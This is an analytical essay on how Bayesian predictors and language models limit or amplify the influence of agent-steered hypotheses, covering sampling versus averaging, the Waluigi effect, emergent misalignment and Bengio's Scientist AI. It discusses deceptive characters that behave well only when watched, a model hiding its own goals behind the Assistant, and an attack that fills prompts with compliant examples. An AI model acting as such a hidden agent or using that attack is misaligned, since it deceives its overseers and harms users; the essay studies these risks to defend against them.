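# Sampling one hypothesis or averaging over the posterior: how far each limits an embedded agent's influence

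## Answering from one hypothesis and answering from a weighted average

When the evidence fits several explanations, a Bayesian predictor gives each one a weight and updates the weights as new data come in. It can then produce a single answer in two ways. It can draw one explanation at random, with probability equal to its weight, and answer as if that explanation were true. Or it can work out the answer under every explanation and report the weighted average.

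For most purposes the difference is one of accuracy, but it affects safety if one of the explanations contains an agent, meaning something with its own goals that chooses answers for their effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) raises this possibility about its own proposal for a purely predictive AI system. The weighted collection might include explanations that fit the data and "also encode hidden directives or goals". The agent determines the answer if the predictor draws such an explanation, but influences it only in proportion to the explanation's weight if the predictor averages. Working out how much protection averaging gives is mostly elementary arithmetic, but the result depends on details such as whether the predictor publishes a probability or acts on a random draw from it.

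### Hypotheses, weights and the posterior average

A kitchen lamp does not come on during a storm. Either the bulb has burnt out, the kitchen's circuit breaker has tripped, or the whole street has lost power. Each of these is a hypothesis, meaning a complete explanation of the data that assigns a probability to every answer the predictor might have to give. Before checking anything else, the householder assigns starting weights, called the prior, of 0.6 to the bulb, 0.2 to the breaker and 0.2 to a power cut.

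Through the window, the neighbour's house is dark. A power cut would make that certain; without one, the house is dark perhaps one evening in four. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability it gave to the dark house yields 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.40, gives the posterior, whose weights add up to 1: 0.375 for the bulb, 0.125 for the breaker and 0.5 for the power cut. The posterior mass of a hypothesis or a group of hypotheses, written w, is its share of this total.

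The burnt-out-bulb hypothesis gives a probability of 0.96 that the lamp will work with a new bulb, because a new bulb is occasionally faulty. The other two hypotheses give 0. The posterior average, also called the mixture, is 0.375 × 0.96 = 0.36, which is the probability the evidence supports. A householder who sampled one hypothesis instead would answer 0.96 three times in eight and 0 the rest of the time.

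Bengio and colleagues also build their posterior by multiplying each theory's prior weight by its fit to the data. They add the rule that the prior weight falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so a theory one bit longer than its rival starts with half the weight.

Many hypotheses contain agents and are harmless. A shopkeeper's theory of next week's sales includes customers who compare prices and sometimes lie about their budgets, but no customer chooses the forecast. Now suppose the data is the shop's sales ledger, and the hypothesis is that a clerk writes it. He has kept it accurate for years because accuracy keeps him in the job, but he will one day enter whatever figure gets the shopkeeper to order stock from his cousin. Predicting the next entry under this hypothesis means working out what the clerk would write, and he decides that based on what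 the shopkeeper will do after reading it. We call this hypothesis agent-steered because an agent in it chooses the answers to serve that agent's goals. In a benign hypothesis, no agent chooses the answers for their effects, though the answers can still be badly wrong.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make a similar distinction for a predictor as a whole, between honestly predicting what agents will do and being an agent that predicts in order to influence outcomes. They also allow that harmful answers might come from "a posterior explaining the data through a hidden strategic actor", which is the agent-steered case. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction*, an essay on the idealised predictor that takes every possible computer program as a hypothesis, is more concrete. It supposes that an agentic hypothesis consists of a faithful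 model of the world plus a specification of a goal, and that the goal might add as little as one bit to the program's length. The essay treats a posterior share of a quarter or an eighth as a problem for a system that checks plans for danger, and a much smaller share as acceptable. A line or two of algebra shows why this share matters.

### What a mass of w can do to one answer

Fix a query and one possible answer to it, y. Sort the hypotheses into the agent-steered ones, with combined mass w, and the benign ones, with mass 1 − w. Write A(y) for the probability that the agent-steered group gives to y and B(y) for the probability that the benign group gives to y, each group averaged by its own internal weights. The posterior average is then

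P(y) = (1 − w) · B(y) + w · A(y).

Subtract B(y), which is the number the predictor would have published if it had no agent-steered hypotheses at all:

P(y) − B(y) = w · (A(y) − B(y)).

A(y) and B(y) are both probabilities, so they differ by at most 1, and the published probability therefore moves by at most w. This bound holds however intelligent the agent is. It also holds whether w is the weight of one hypothesis or the total weight of a thousand whose agents coordinate perfectly. The same bound applies to sets of answers, such as "any answer that would lead to an evacuation", because the probability of a set is also between 0 and 1.

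An agent with little weight can make a remote event look much more likely than it is, but it can't hide a likely one. The agent can set A(y) anywhere from 0 to 1, so P(y) can fall anywhere between (1 − w) · B(y) and (1 − w) · B(y) + w. If w = 0.01, a benign probability of 0.30 can end up between 0.297 and 0.307. A benign probability of 0.001 can rise to about 0.011, eleven times its original value, but can fall only to 0.00099. With this weight, the agent can lower a benign probability by at most 1% of its value. That limit is the more useful part of the result for anyone worried about a predictor that conceals danger.

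Limiting how far a malign hypothesis can shift the published number doesn't necessarily limit its effect on what people do. Suppose the benign hypotheses put two answers at 0.502 and 0.498, and the user acts on whichever is higher. A malign hypothesis with a posterior mass of 0.01 can reverse the order. The guarantee helps users whose decisions don't depend on such small differences.

The w in the formula is the mass on the agent-steered hypotheses at the moment of answering, after the predictor has conditioned on the query's content. A query whose content is ten times likelier under those hypotheses than under the others would raise w from 0.01 to about 0.09. This effect matters most for the universal prior.

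### A hundred queries

Suppose w stays at 0.01 while the predictor answers 100 queries. A predictor that samples can either draw one hypothesis at the start and keep it for the whole series, which is called commitment, or draw again for each query.

| | Draw once and commit | Draw afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives at least one answer | 1% | 63% |
| Agent gives three particular answers, named in advance | 1% | one in a million |
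| Agent gives all 100 answers | 1% | 1 in 10^200 |
| Average number of answers the agent gives | 1 | 1 |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99^100, and the one in a million is 0.01 cubed. The bottom row is the same in both columns because neither way of sampling reduces the agent's influence on average, though they spread that influence out differently.

Under commitment, the agent has a 1% chance of answering every query and otherwise answers none. If it answers them all, it can plan across the whole series, for example by supporting a false answer to query 12 with matching false answers to queries 40 and 77. With a fresh draw for each query, the agent will probably answer at least one, and it has about an 8% chance of answering three or more. But it cannot choose which queries it answers, and nearly all the other answers come from hypotheses that contradict it.

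Whether fresh draws or commitment is safer depends on what the harm requires. If it requires three specific answers that support each other, it is 10,000 times less likely under fresh draws than under commitment. A query is decisive if its answer settles a high-stakes outcome, so that one wrong answer is enough to cause harm. When all hundred queries are decisive, commitment is safer, because harm is 63 times as likely under fresh draws. When only one is decisive, the agent has a 1% chance of answering it under either rule.

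Publishing the averaged probability removes the random choice of hypothesis, so the agent never determines a reply alone. It can move each of the 100 published numbers by at most 0.01.

A user can easily lose this protection by turning the published probability into a random answer. Suppose the user wants a yes or no and draws it from the averaged distribution, so that a published 0.36 becomes "yes" 36% of the time. The chance of getting answer y is then (1 − w) · B(y) + w · A(y), the same as if the system had drawn a hypothesis first and then drawn an answer from it. Nobody who sees only the answer can tell which method the system used. A user who draws from the average on each of the 100 queries therefore gets the results in the right-hand column of the table, including the 63%. To keep the benefit of averaging, the user has to treat the number as a probability, for instance by comparing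 it with a threshold or weighing expected losses.

If the predictor adds each drawn answer to its own data before it draws the next, it can end up committed to one hypothesis without any rule requiring this, because it treats its own output as evidence. Suppose the agent would give the first answer with certainty and the benign hypotheses would give it with probability 0.01. Counting that answer as evidence multiplies the odds on the agent-steered hypothesis by 100, which raises w from 0.01 to about 0.5. A second answer of the same kind raises it to 0.99. In general, this procedure gives any whole series of answers exactly the same probability as commitment does. This follows from the definition of the mixture in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) as a weighted sum over entire sequences, since the step-by-step predictions with updated weights are ratios of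 those sums.

### Answering from the most probable hypothesis

A simpler option than sampling or averaging is to always answer from the hypothesis with the largest posterior mass. Something close to this happens by default. Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that a training set often has many equally good explanations, and that a learner does just as well under the usual training objectives if it places all its belief in one of them.

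If one agent-steered hypothesis has a mass of 0.02 and 98 benign ones have 0.01 each, answering from the most probable hypothesis lets the agent determine every answer. This happens even though 98% of the mass lies elsewhere, and even if all 98 benign hypotheses agree on every query. Sampling would give the agent's hypothesis a 2% chance of being selected, and averaging would let the agent move each probability by at most 0.02.

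A fair complaint against the rule is that its result depends on an arbitrary choice about how to divide up the hypotheses. If the 98 benign hypotheses in the example are slight variants of one idea, someone else might have written them as a single hypothesis with a mass of 0.98, and the same rule would then give the agent no influence. The weighted average is the same however one divides the hypotheses.

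*Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* raises a similar objection to a related rule. The essay asks whether a predictor could eliminate agentic hypotheses by penalising length more heavily, so that each extra bit divides the weight by 4 or 8 instead of 2, which it calls lowering the temperature. At temperature zero, only the simplest hypothesis that fits the data counts. This does remove agents if a goal always adds length, because the simplest hypothesis is then benign. But if the agent-steered hypothesis is the simplest, as it could well be in the case where one hypothesis has weight 0.02 and 98 others have 0.01 each, it gets all the weight. The essay's own objection doesn't depend on agents. On a question that the data leave open, ordinary weighting might sensibly report 50%, whereas the temperature-zero predictor reports whatever its one remaining hypothesis implies, possibly with great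 confidence.

### A guarantee over the whole series

The per-query bound takes w as given, but over a long series of queries w changes as the predictor learns how some of its answers turned out. Suppose an agent-steered hypothesis with a mass of 0.01 gives an outcome a probability of 0.1, the benign hypotheses give it 0.9, and the outcome occurs. The agent's odds shrink by a factor of nine, and w drops to about 0.0011. A false answer that is later discovered therefore reduces the agent's influence on later queries. There is a guarantee for the whole series that accounts for this loss without tracking w step by step.

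The guarantee concerns log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to what actually happened incurs a loss of log(1/p), in base 2, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. Adding up the losses over a series gives the log loss for the series as a whole. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* has the derivation in three lines. The probability that the average gives to a series is a sum with one term per hypothesis, namely the hypothesis's prior mass times the probability it gives to the series. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. In particular, if the true hypothesis has prior mass m,

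probability from the average ≥ m × probability from the true hypothesis.

Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns this into

total loss of the average ≤ total loss of the true hypothesis + log(1/m).

If the true hypothesis has a prior mass of 2^-20, roughly one in a million, the weighted average does worse than it by at most 20 bits over the whole series. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) states the same bound and stresses that the constant depends on the hypothesis but not on the length of the series. The bound holds for every possible series, not just in expectation, but it requires the collection to contain the true hypothesis, or at least one that predicts well. Other ways of scoring errors give weaker results. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* assumes that the collection contains the true distribution, and bounds the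 expected excess loss by a quantity that grows with the square root of the loss that a fully informed predictor would suffer.

How reassuring this is depends on m. *Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* describes log(1/m) as an error budget. The average uses up one bit each time the true program gives an observation twice the probability that the average gave it. For a program of 100 megabytes, the budget is about 800 million bits. Although the budget is finite, the errors can occur at any time, so it gives little assurance about the next answer.

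The same inequality bounds the agent's part in the damage much more tightly. Treating all the benign hypotheses as one hypothesis with a prior mass of 0.99 shows that, over the entire series, the average loses at most log(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits, more than it would have without any agent-steered hypotheses. The rest of the 20 bits comes from not knowing which benign hypothesis is right.

The limit applies to net loss, so an agent can offset a large error on one query by predicting well beforehand. Suppose the agent-steered hypothesis predicts better than the benign ones until its mass has risen from 0.01 to 0.5. By then, including it has gained the average about 0.99 bits. On a decisive query, the agent then gives probability 0 to the correct answer, while the benign hypotheses give it probability 1. The published probability is 0.5 instead of 1, a loss of one bit, which leaves a net loss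 of 0.0145 bits, still within the limit. The limit doesn't cover queries whose true answers never reach the predictor, so the agent loses no mass by answering those falsely.

### How often a random draw is wrong

Sampling one hypothesis takes less computation than averaging directly over the posterior. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) reports that for its neural networks a single draw from the posterior takes on the order of 100 seconds on a graphics processor, and computing the average directly requires many independent draws. By a classical result, a single draw does not do much worse than the average.

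The result comes from Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*. Their learner sees a sequence of items and has to label each one yes or no, learning the correct label after every guess. They compare two methods. The Bayes algorithm takes a weighted vote of all the hypotheses that fit the labels so far and goes with the majority. The Gibbs algorithm draws one of those hypotheses at random, by posterior weight, and follows it. (They mention the most probable hypothesis too, but only to warn that it "may do quite poorly" at prediction, although it has the best chance of being exactly right.)

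Let p be the share of the posterior mass on hypotheses that predict yes for the next item. If the posterior describes the learner's situation correctly, the true label is yes with probability p. The weighted vote is then wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A randomly drawn hypothesis is wrong when it disagrees with the true label, which has probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p). This is at most twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, so a randomly drawn hypothesis errs, in expectation, at most twice as often as the best possible prediction. At p = 0.8, the vote is wrong 20% of the time and the random draw 32%. At p = 0.99, the figures are 1% and 1.98%.

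When the answers are numbers and the penalty is the squared error, the expected error of a single draw is exactly twice that of the average. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* uses this identity to avoid the computation that averaging requires, by measuring the error of a single draw and halving it. The identity is easy to confuse with a bound on how much worse a majority vote can be than a single draw. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) shows that the vote is wrong at most twice as often as a random draw, because whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the mass is wrong too. For example, if 51% of the mass is wrong, the vote is certain to be wrong, while a draw has a 51% chance of being wrong.

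The 1994 result depends on conditions that are strict for agents. The items can come in any fixed sequence, but the labels must be free of noise, and the true hypothesis must be drawn from the learner's own prior. Haussler and colleagues also consider learners with the wrong prior. In that case, the argument for the factor of two no longer holds, and their bounds on the total number of mistakes include an added penalty for the distance between the learner's prior and the real one.

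If the learner's prior is right, an agent-steered hypothesis with a mass of 0.01 has a 1% chance of being true, in which case following the agent is correct. The safety concern is a hypothesis that is wrong on the queries that matter but has kept its mass. If the true hypothesis is benign, and all the benign hypotheses agree with it while the agent's 1% dissents, the weighted vote makes no mistakes and the random draw makes one in a hundred. The draw's error rate is therefore not bounded by any constant multiple of the vote's. The theorem also counts every mistake as equal, whereas an agent that can tell which query is decisive would save its one mistake for that query.

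## A language model that writes in character

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A predictor that draws from its average over hypotheses and then counts the result as evidence tends to commit to one hypothesis, and a language model repeats these two steps hundreds of times in a single reply. If its hypotheses are possible authors of the text, a malicious author with a small weight will sometimes write the whole reply.

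### Speakers and their weights

Suppose someone posts a photo of a wild mushroom on a web forum, and the first reply begins "That one's fine". The writer could be a mycologist, an overconfident forager or a prankster, and each would continue differently. A model predicting the next word can't tell which of them is writing, so the best it can do is weight their likely continuations. The writer Janus developed this idea in 2022. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* summarizes it by saying that a model rarely has enough text to identify the process that produced it, and so simulates "a weighted superposition of many possible generative processes".

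Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, added that the weights on possible speakers change in a roughly Bayesian way as the model reads a prompt. A prompt therefore works by making the unwanted speakers implausible. Describing a character as having "9000 IQ" to get better answers can backfire, because real people don't have such scores. The description mostly raises the weight of bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes to serve the plot.

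*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, gives the most developed version of this idea, which it credits to Janus, Shanahan and colleagues (2023) and several others. On this account, a model first learns a distribution over characters by predicting huge amounts of text. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so hypotheses that predicted the desired response gain weight and the others lose it. According to the paper, the result is still a distribution, and both chance and the conversation affect which Assistant appears.

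This would explain why a model trained to slip security flaws into code, without the user asking for them, can start talking about harming humans in unrelated conversations. If a malicious assistant would insert such a flaw half the time and a decent one 1% of the time, each example multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. But if the user asks for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the example barely changes the odds. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same code with such a request added don't become broadly misaligned.

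Training is limited for the same reason. Nardo points out that a deceptive character would give the approved answers during training because it knows someone is watching. If it gives them as reliably as an honest character does, training doesn't change the relative odds of the two.

Almost every speaker, including a helpful one, chooses words for their effect on a reader and is therefore agent-steered in the sense defined earlier. For a language model, the useful definition of w is the combined weight of the speakers with harmful goals.

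### Averaging every token, committing to one speaker

Although the model averages over all such speakers to predict each token, its distribution over whole texts is provably the same as if it had drawn one speaker at the start and let that speaker write everything. The averaging therefore doesn't protect the model from them.

Let π(s) be the weight of speaker s after the prompt, and μ_s(x1…xt) the probability that s would write the tokens x1 to xt. If someone draws a speaker by weight and lets that speaker write the whole text, the probability of getting x1…xt is

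M(x1…xt) = Σ_s π(s) · μ_s(x1…xt).

Now generate the text token by token instead. Once the model has written x1…x(t−1), Bayes' rule gives speaker s the weight

π(s) · μ_s(x1…x(t−1)) / M(x1…x(t−1)).

The model averages the speakers' probabilities for the next token using these weights. Multiplying a speaker's probability for the text so far by its probability for the next token gives its probability for the longer text, so the average comes to

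p(xt | x1…x(t−1)) = M(x1…xt) / M(x1…x(t−1)).

The probability of the whole text is the product of these fractions. Each numerator cancels the next fraction's denominator, and the first denominator is 1, so the product is M(x1…xT), which is also the probability under the single draw.

The model commits to one speaker because it updates the speakers' weights as it writes. Suppose two speakers start with equal weight, and one always writes "yes yes" while the other always writes "no no". The first token is "yes" or "no" with probability 1/2 each. After "yes", the second speaker's weight is zero, so the next token must also be "yes". If the model kept both weights at 1/2, it would write "yes no" or "no yes" half the time, which neither speaker would ever do.

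Real speakers overlap more than this, so the weight takes longer to concentrate on one of them. Suppose a hostile character has a weight of 0.10 and writes a contemptuous sentence half the time, and the other speakers do so 5% of the time. One such sentence multiplies the odds on the hostile character by ten, from 1:9 to 10:9, which raises its weight to 0.53. A second raises the weight to 0.92 and a third to 0.99. By then averaging offers almost no protection, because the hostile character can contribute up to its weight w to each probability, and w is now 0.99.

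The weight on the hostile character usually falls. The chance that the first sentence is contemptuous is only 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of cases, the weight falls to about 0.055, and after ten clean sentences it is about 0.0002. The average weight over all outcomes stays at exactly 0.10, but the hostile character has nearly all the weight in about a tenth of the conversations and almost none in the others.

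At worst, a harmful speaker of weight w writes the entire reply with probability w. Each new conversation starts from the original weights. If w is one in ten thousand, a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day would hold about a hundred of them as the harmful speaker.

### Whether long conversations drift towards the hidden character

Nardo makes a stronger claim, that the hidden character eventually takes over. The essay calls a well-behaved character a luigi and its hidden opposite a waluigi, after the Nintendo characters. A waluigi can imitate a luigi indefinitely, so polite text never rules it out, but one openly rebellious sentence rules out the luigi for good. Nardo therefore conjectures that the waluigis are "attractor states", and that a long enough conversation will end in one.

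A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect* objected that this fails for a perfect Bayesian, using an example of two programs, one that writes random bits and one that writes only zeros. A 1 rules out the zeros program, but no bit rules out the random program, so by Nardo's reasoning the random program should always end up with all the weight. But suppose the two start with equal weight and the predictor has written ten zeros. The random program's weight is now 1 in 1,025, and the chance that the next bit is a 1 is 1 in 2,050. That chance roughly halves with each further zero. By the identity above, the predictor writes zeros forever with probability 1/2, the zeros program's starting weight.

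The objection seems right to careful readers of the proof because it follows directly from it. If only the hidden character would ever write a rebellious sentence, the probability that one appears is at most that character's starting weight, however long the text is.

Nardo's evidence was that users had seen Microsoft's Bing chatbot turn rude but not turn polite again. A fixed chance of drawing a rude speaker at the start would produce the same pattern. Rudeness also probably doesn't rule out a good character, since fiction has plenty of gruff people who turn out to be kind.

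The argument against drift applies only to text the model itself has sampled. A user can supply evidence that the model would almost never have produced. If a user pastes in three contemptuous sentences as the assistant's earlier replies, the probability of the hostile character rises from 0.10 to 0.99. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for a known attack, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The examples amount to overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

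### Single tokens that settle an answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for the points where a model commits to an answer. They had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, answer questions from seven tasks, including arithmetic, general knowledge and story writing. For each question they recorded one reply and went back through it token by token. Wherever another token had at least a 5% chance of appearing, they substituted it and had the model finish the reply 30 times. They used these completions to estimate how likely each final answer was at every point in the text. The procedure uses about a million tokens per question, so they tested only around 30 questions for most tasks.

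One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer among the resampled replies up to token 34. At that token the recorded reply named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and from then on nearly every continuation gave her as the final answer. The reply's next sentence put Sara in a film she had not appeared in. An estimate of the model's confidence would have been about 40% at the first token of this reply and about 100% at the last.

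The recorded reply used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step instead of sampling one. Its answer was still not the most probable one overall. This can happen when several less likely tokens all lead to another answer and their combined probability is higher, much as a single hypothesis can be chosen over 98 less probable ones that agree.

In a physics question, the model's answer depended on a single digit. Its equation worked out to 8.9, the correct answer, but when it stated the result, it gave the digit 9 a probability of 54% and the digit 8 only 29%, and it answered 9.8. Some forks were in unexpected places, such as a word problem where the most likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

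Such abrupt changes were much more common in some tasks than in others. Bigelow and colleagues found that 63% of replies to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names contained at least one, compared with 43% on MMLU (a set of multiple-choice exam questions), 27% on grade-school maths problems, 7% of stories and none of the replies about coin flips. They also estimated the chance that a sampled reply would finish without a turn that greatly changed the likely outcome. The averages ranged from 13% on MMLU to 33% on a set of algebra problems.

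These results are good evidence that the model commits to something, but not necessarily to a character. The actress example looks more like a model making up a fact and then staying consistent with it. Bigelow and colleagues mention a Bayesian choice among hidden concepts as one possible explanation. They also suggest a plainer one, that a model may decide what to say as it goes, whereas people usually have some plan before they speak. A person who says "hole" when they meant "hotel" will correct themselves, but a model may carry on with a story about a hole.

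### What a vote over samples would return

If a harmful speaker controls some replies fully and others not at all, an obvious remedy is to generate several replies and take the majority answer. This would have corrected the mistake in the actress example, where the most common answer among replies sampled from the beginning was right.

Suppose the hostile character, again with a weight of 0.10, gives a harmful answer to a yes-or-no question that every other speaker answers properly. One sample is harmful 10% of the time, while the majority answer among eleven independent samples is harmful about 3 times in 10,000. The vote works because it approximates checking whether the averaged probability of the harmful answer is above one half.

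But the samples have to start before the model has committed to a character or an answer. If eleven replies are sampled after two contemptuous sentences, each starts with the hostile character at a probability of 0.92, so that character will almost always win the vote. Resampling the actress question after token 34 would likewise have kept returning Mia Sara. A developer who reruns only the last step of a long task has the same problem.

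A majority vote also helps only when the harmful speaker is in the minority. That isn't guaranteed after the kind of training that produces emergent misalignment, as researchers call the insecure-code result. If training has raised the malicious persona's weight to 60%, a single sample is harmful 60% of the time and a majority of eleven samples is harmful about 75% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the most common one may come from a minority. If the other speakers hold 80% of the weight but split evenly over five answers, each of those answers gets 16%, and a persona that puts its 20% behind a single answer wins.

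### How far language models update as Bayesians

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that the model keeps weights on speakers and updates them correctly. The identity can't establish this, because any distribution over texts can be written as a mixture. In the extreme case, there is one "speaker" for every possible text, who writes only that text. The theory has content only if a manageable number of coherent characters accounts for what the model writes.

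Some of the better evidence comes from inside the models. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, studied versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and found an internal feature that also becomes active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the feature made the model's behavior worse, and suppressing it improved the behavior. Lu and colleagues (2025) found an internal direction that separates the Assistant from other characters and that already exists in models before assistant training.

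Other behaviour fits this account badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, told the user that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct after all. No plausible speaker writes like this, and a Bayesian mixture of coherent speakers never produces a text that none of them would write. Marks and colleagues think the model was trying to portray an Assistant about whom it had learned contradictory things, and did it badly. They may be right, but an explanation that covers both failed and successful portrayals is hard to refute.

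They leave open a more serious possibility, that the model has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. Such an agent would set the speakers' weights rather than be one of the speakers, so no limit based on a speaker's weight would apply to it.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how well models update when asked outright for probabilities. They first measured coherence, meaning whether the answers obey the basic rules of probability. A model that gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that together return 1, a guaranteed loss known as a Dutch book. The researchers used 30 scenarios built from forecasting questions. When they asked the related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked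 them in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. This is roughly what one would expect if each conversation draws its own speaker, although Filbry and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that separate conversations share no record.

The second measure was fidelity, or how close the model's stated posterior was to the exact one. It was scored as the extra log loss a user would expect from relying on the model's probabilities when the exact ones are right. In one environment, the model identified an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. In the other, it classified invented proteins from measurements, and the prompt gave every relevant probability.

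Models that had to answer immediately did poorly in both. In one protein example, the exact posterior was 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357, which ranks the proteins correctly but turns odds of 29 to 1 into less than 2 to 1. When the researchers let it reason first, it gave the exact figures. On harder versions that need numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro without code execution described a simulation it hadn't run and gave 0.847 for a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. With code execution, it gave 0.266.

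These were stated beliefs about animals and proteins, so they are weak evidence about the implicit weights on speakers. A model that reasons its way to the right posterior has written out a calculation, which a competent character could do whether or not the next-token probabilities behind it follow Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier studies that bear more directly on those probabilities. These studies found that models weight evidence differently depending on its position in the prompt. An exact Bayesian would give the hostile character above the same weight after three contemptuous sentences and five clean ones, whatever their order. In a real model the order probably matters, so the figures of 0.53, 0.92 and 0.99 are best read as describing the ideal case.

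When a user asks a chatbot how likely something is and it writes "90%", that number is text sampled from whichever speaker the conversation has settled on. To get the average over speakers, the user has to read the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" directly, before it has written any reasoning, or sample many complete replies and count the answers. Bengio and colleagues instead propose building a system that outputs the averaged probability.

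## The Scientist AI predictor, which averages by design

A language model averages over possible authors to predict each word, but it then samples one word and conditions on it as evidence, which undoes the protection that averaging gives. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a system that would report the averaged probability without sampling from it. They call it Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who wants to understand the world and has no stake in what happens. Reporting the average would limit an agent-steered hypothesis's influence to its posterior mass, but only to the extent that the system actually averages, and the limit would offer little protection if such hypotheses held much of the mass.

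### From theories to one probability

The design has two parts. One is the world model, a neural network that generates theories to explain the data. Each theory is a set of statements, in ordinary or formal language, with an account of which ones cause which others. Training aims to make the network generate each theory with a frequency proportional to its posterior probability. This only requires estimating, for each theory the network tries, the product of its prior weight and its fit to the data, without the infeasible step of summing over all possible theories.

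The other part, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. The correct value is the posterior average, but there are too many theories to compute it exactly. A second network therefore learns to approximate it by training on invented cases from the world model. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to get closer to the exact average with more computing power, because the world model can generate unlimited cases.

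The Scientist AI predictor is designed to average over theories mainly because a single theory can be confidently wrong about danger. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one puts the probability that an action causes harm at 0.8 and the other puts it at 0. A system that settles on one theory reports either 0.8 or 0, more or less by chance. The average is 0.4, which is high enough for any sensible check to block the action.

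The inference machine keeps no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same answer. Unlike a language model's earlier words, its earlier answers don't count as evidence, so an agent-steered hypothesis has the same probability mass at the start of the thousandth query as at the start of the first. Users can undo this by pasting old answers into new queries, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a way to turn the system into an agent.

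An agent in a hypothesis can coordinate its answers even without memory. The hypothesis implies an answer to every query, so false answers to different queries can match, much as two suspects who agreed on a story beforehand can tell it in separate rooms.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a short critique posted online, objects that training on human writing would again produce a model that can play a malicious character. The full design is meant to avoid this by recording most text as a claim that somebody made, so that a liar's words are evidence about the liar. The objection is harder to answer for the short-term plan of fine-tuning an existing language model into a guardrail while work on the full system continues. Such a model already gives some weight to malicious speakers, and fine-tuning may not remove it.

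### Whether a single correct answer leaves an agent any freedom

An agent can't influence anything unless it has a choice. Bengio and colleagues argue that if every query has exactly one correct probability, and training pushes the network towards it, an agent hidden in the network has nothing to choose. Answering 0.2 when the correct value is 0.3 is an error, and training reduces errors. The argument fails wherever several answers are equally correct, so Bengio and colleagues try to eliminate those cases.

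Contradictory questions are one source of such cases. The probability of Y given X is the probability of X and Y together, divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and the network could return any number without penalty. The design therefore rejects such questions.

It also rejects questions whose conditions are extremely improbable, which helps limit the agent's influence because conditioning on such an event can greatly increase the weight of agent-steered hypotheses. Suppose the benign hypotheses give a condition X a probability of one in a billion, and agent-steered hypotheses with a mass of 0.01 give it one in a million. Conditioning on X multiplies the odds on the agent-steered hypotheses by 1,000 and raises their mass to 0.91. The question still has a unique correct answer, but those hypotheses have almost all of the weight in it.

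Forecasts that affect what they predict can also have several correct answers. If a trusted system puts the chance of a bank run at 5%, depositors stay calm and 5% is about right. If it says 90%, they rush to withdraw and 90% is about right. A predictor that can pick either number has power over the bank. The 2025 remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, which leaves one answer. Bengio and colleagues (2026) instead have the predictor estimate the chance of a run for each number it might publish. Ordinary code outside the predictor then chooses among the self-consistent numbers, using rules that people can inspect. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, the organisation building the system, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that answering such what-if questions accurately is still an open problem.

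Even if all these remedies work, they only limit the network. The unique correct answer is the posterior average, which includes the contribution of the agent-steered hypotheses, and a perfectly trained network would reproduce that contribution exactly. Uniqueness stops the network from adding an agenda of its own, but it doesn't remove the influence of those hypotheses, so the size of w still matters.

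### What it costs to attach an agenda to a theory

Bengio and colleagues give two tentative reasons to expect w to be small. The first is that a theory with a hidden agenda must describe the agenda as well as the world, which takes extra bits, and each extra bit halves the theory's prior weight. They expect an elaborate agenda to need many more than ten extra bits, and ten would already divide the weight by 2^10, or 1,024.

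This is correct for any one agenda, but w is the total mass of all of them. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits. If each one spells out a different agenda, the theory has 1,024 agent-steered versions, each with 1/1,024 of its weight, and together they weigh as much as the original. Longer agendas are each less likely, but there are proportionally more of them, so the total stays the same. With 20-bit agendas, there are about a million versions, each with about a millionth of the weight.

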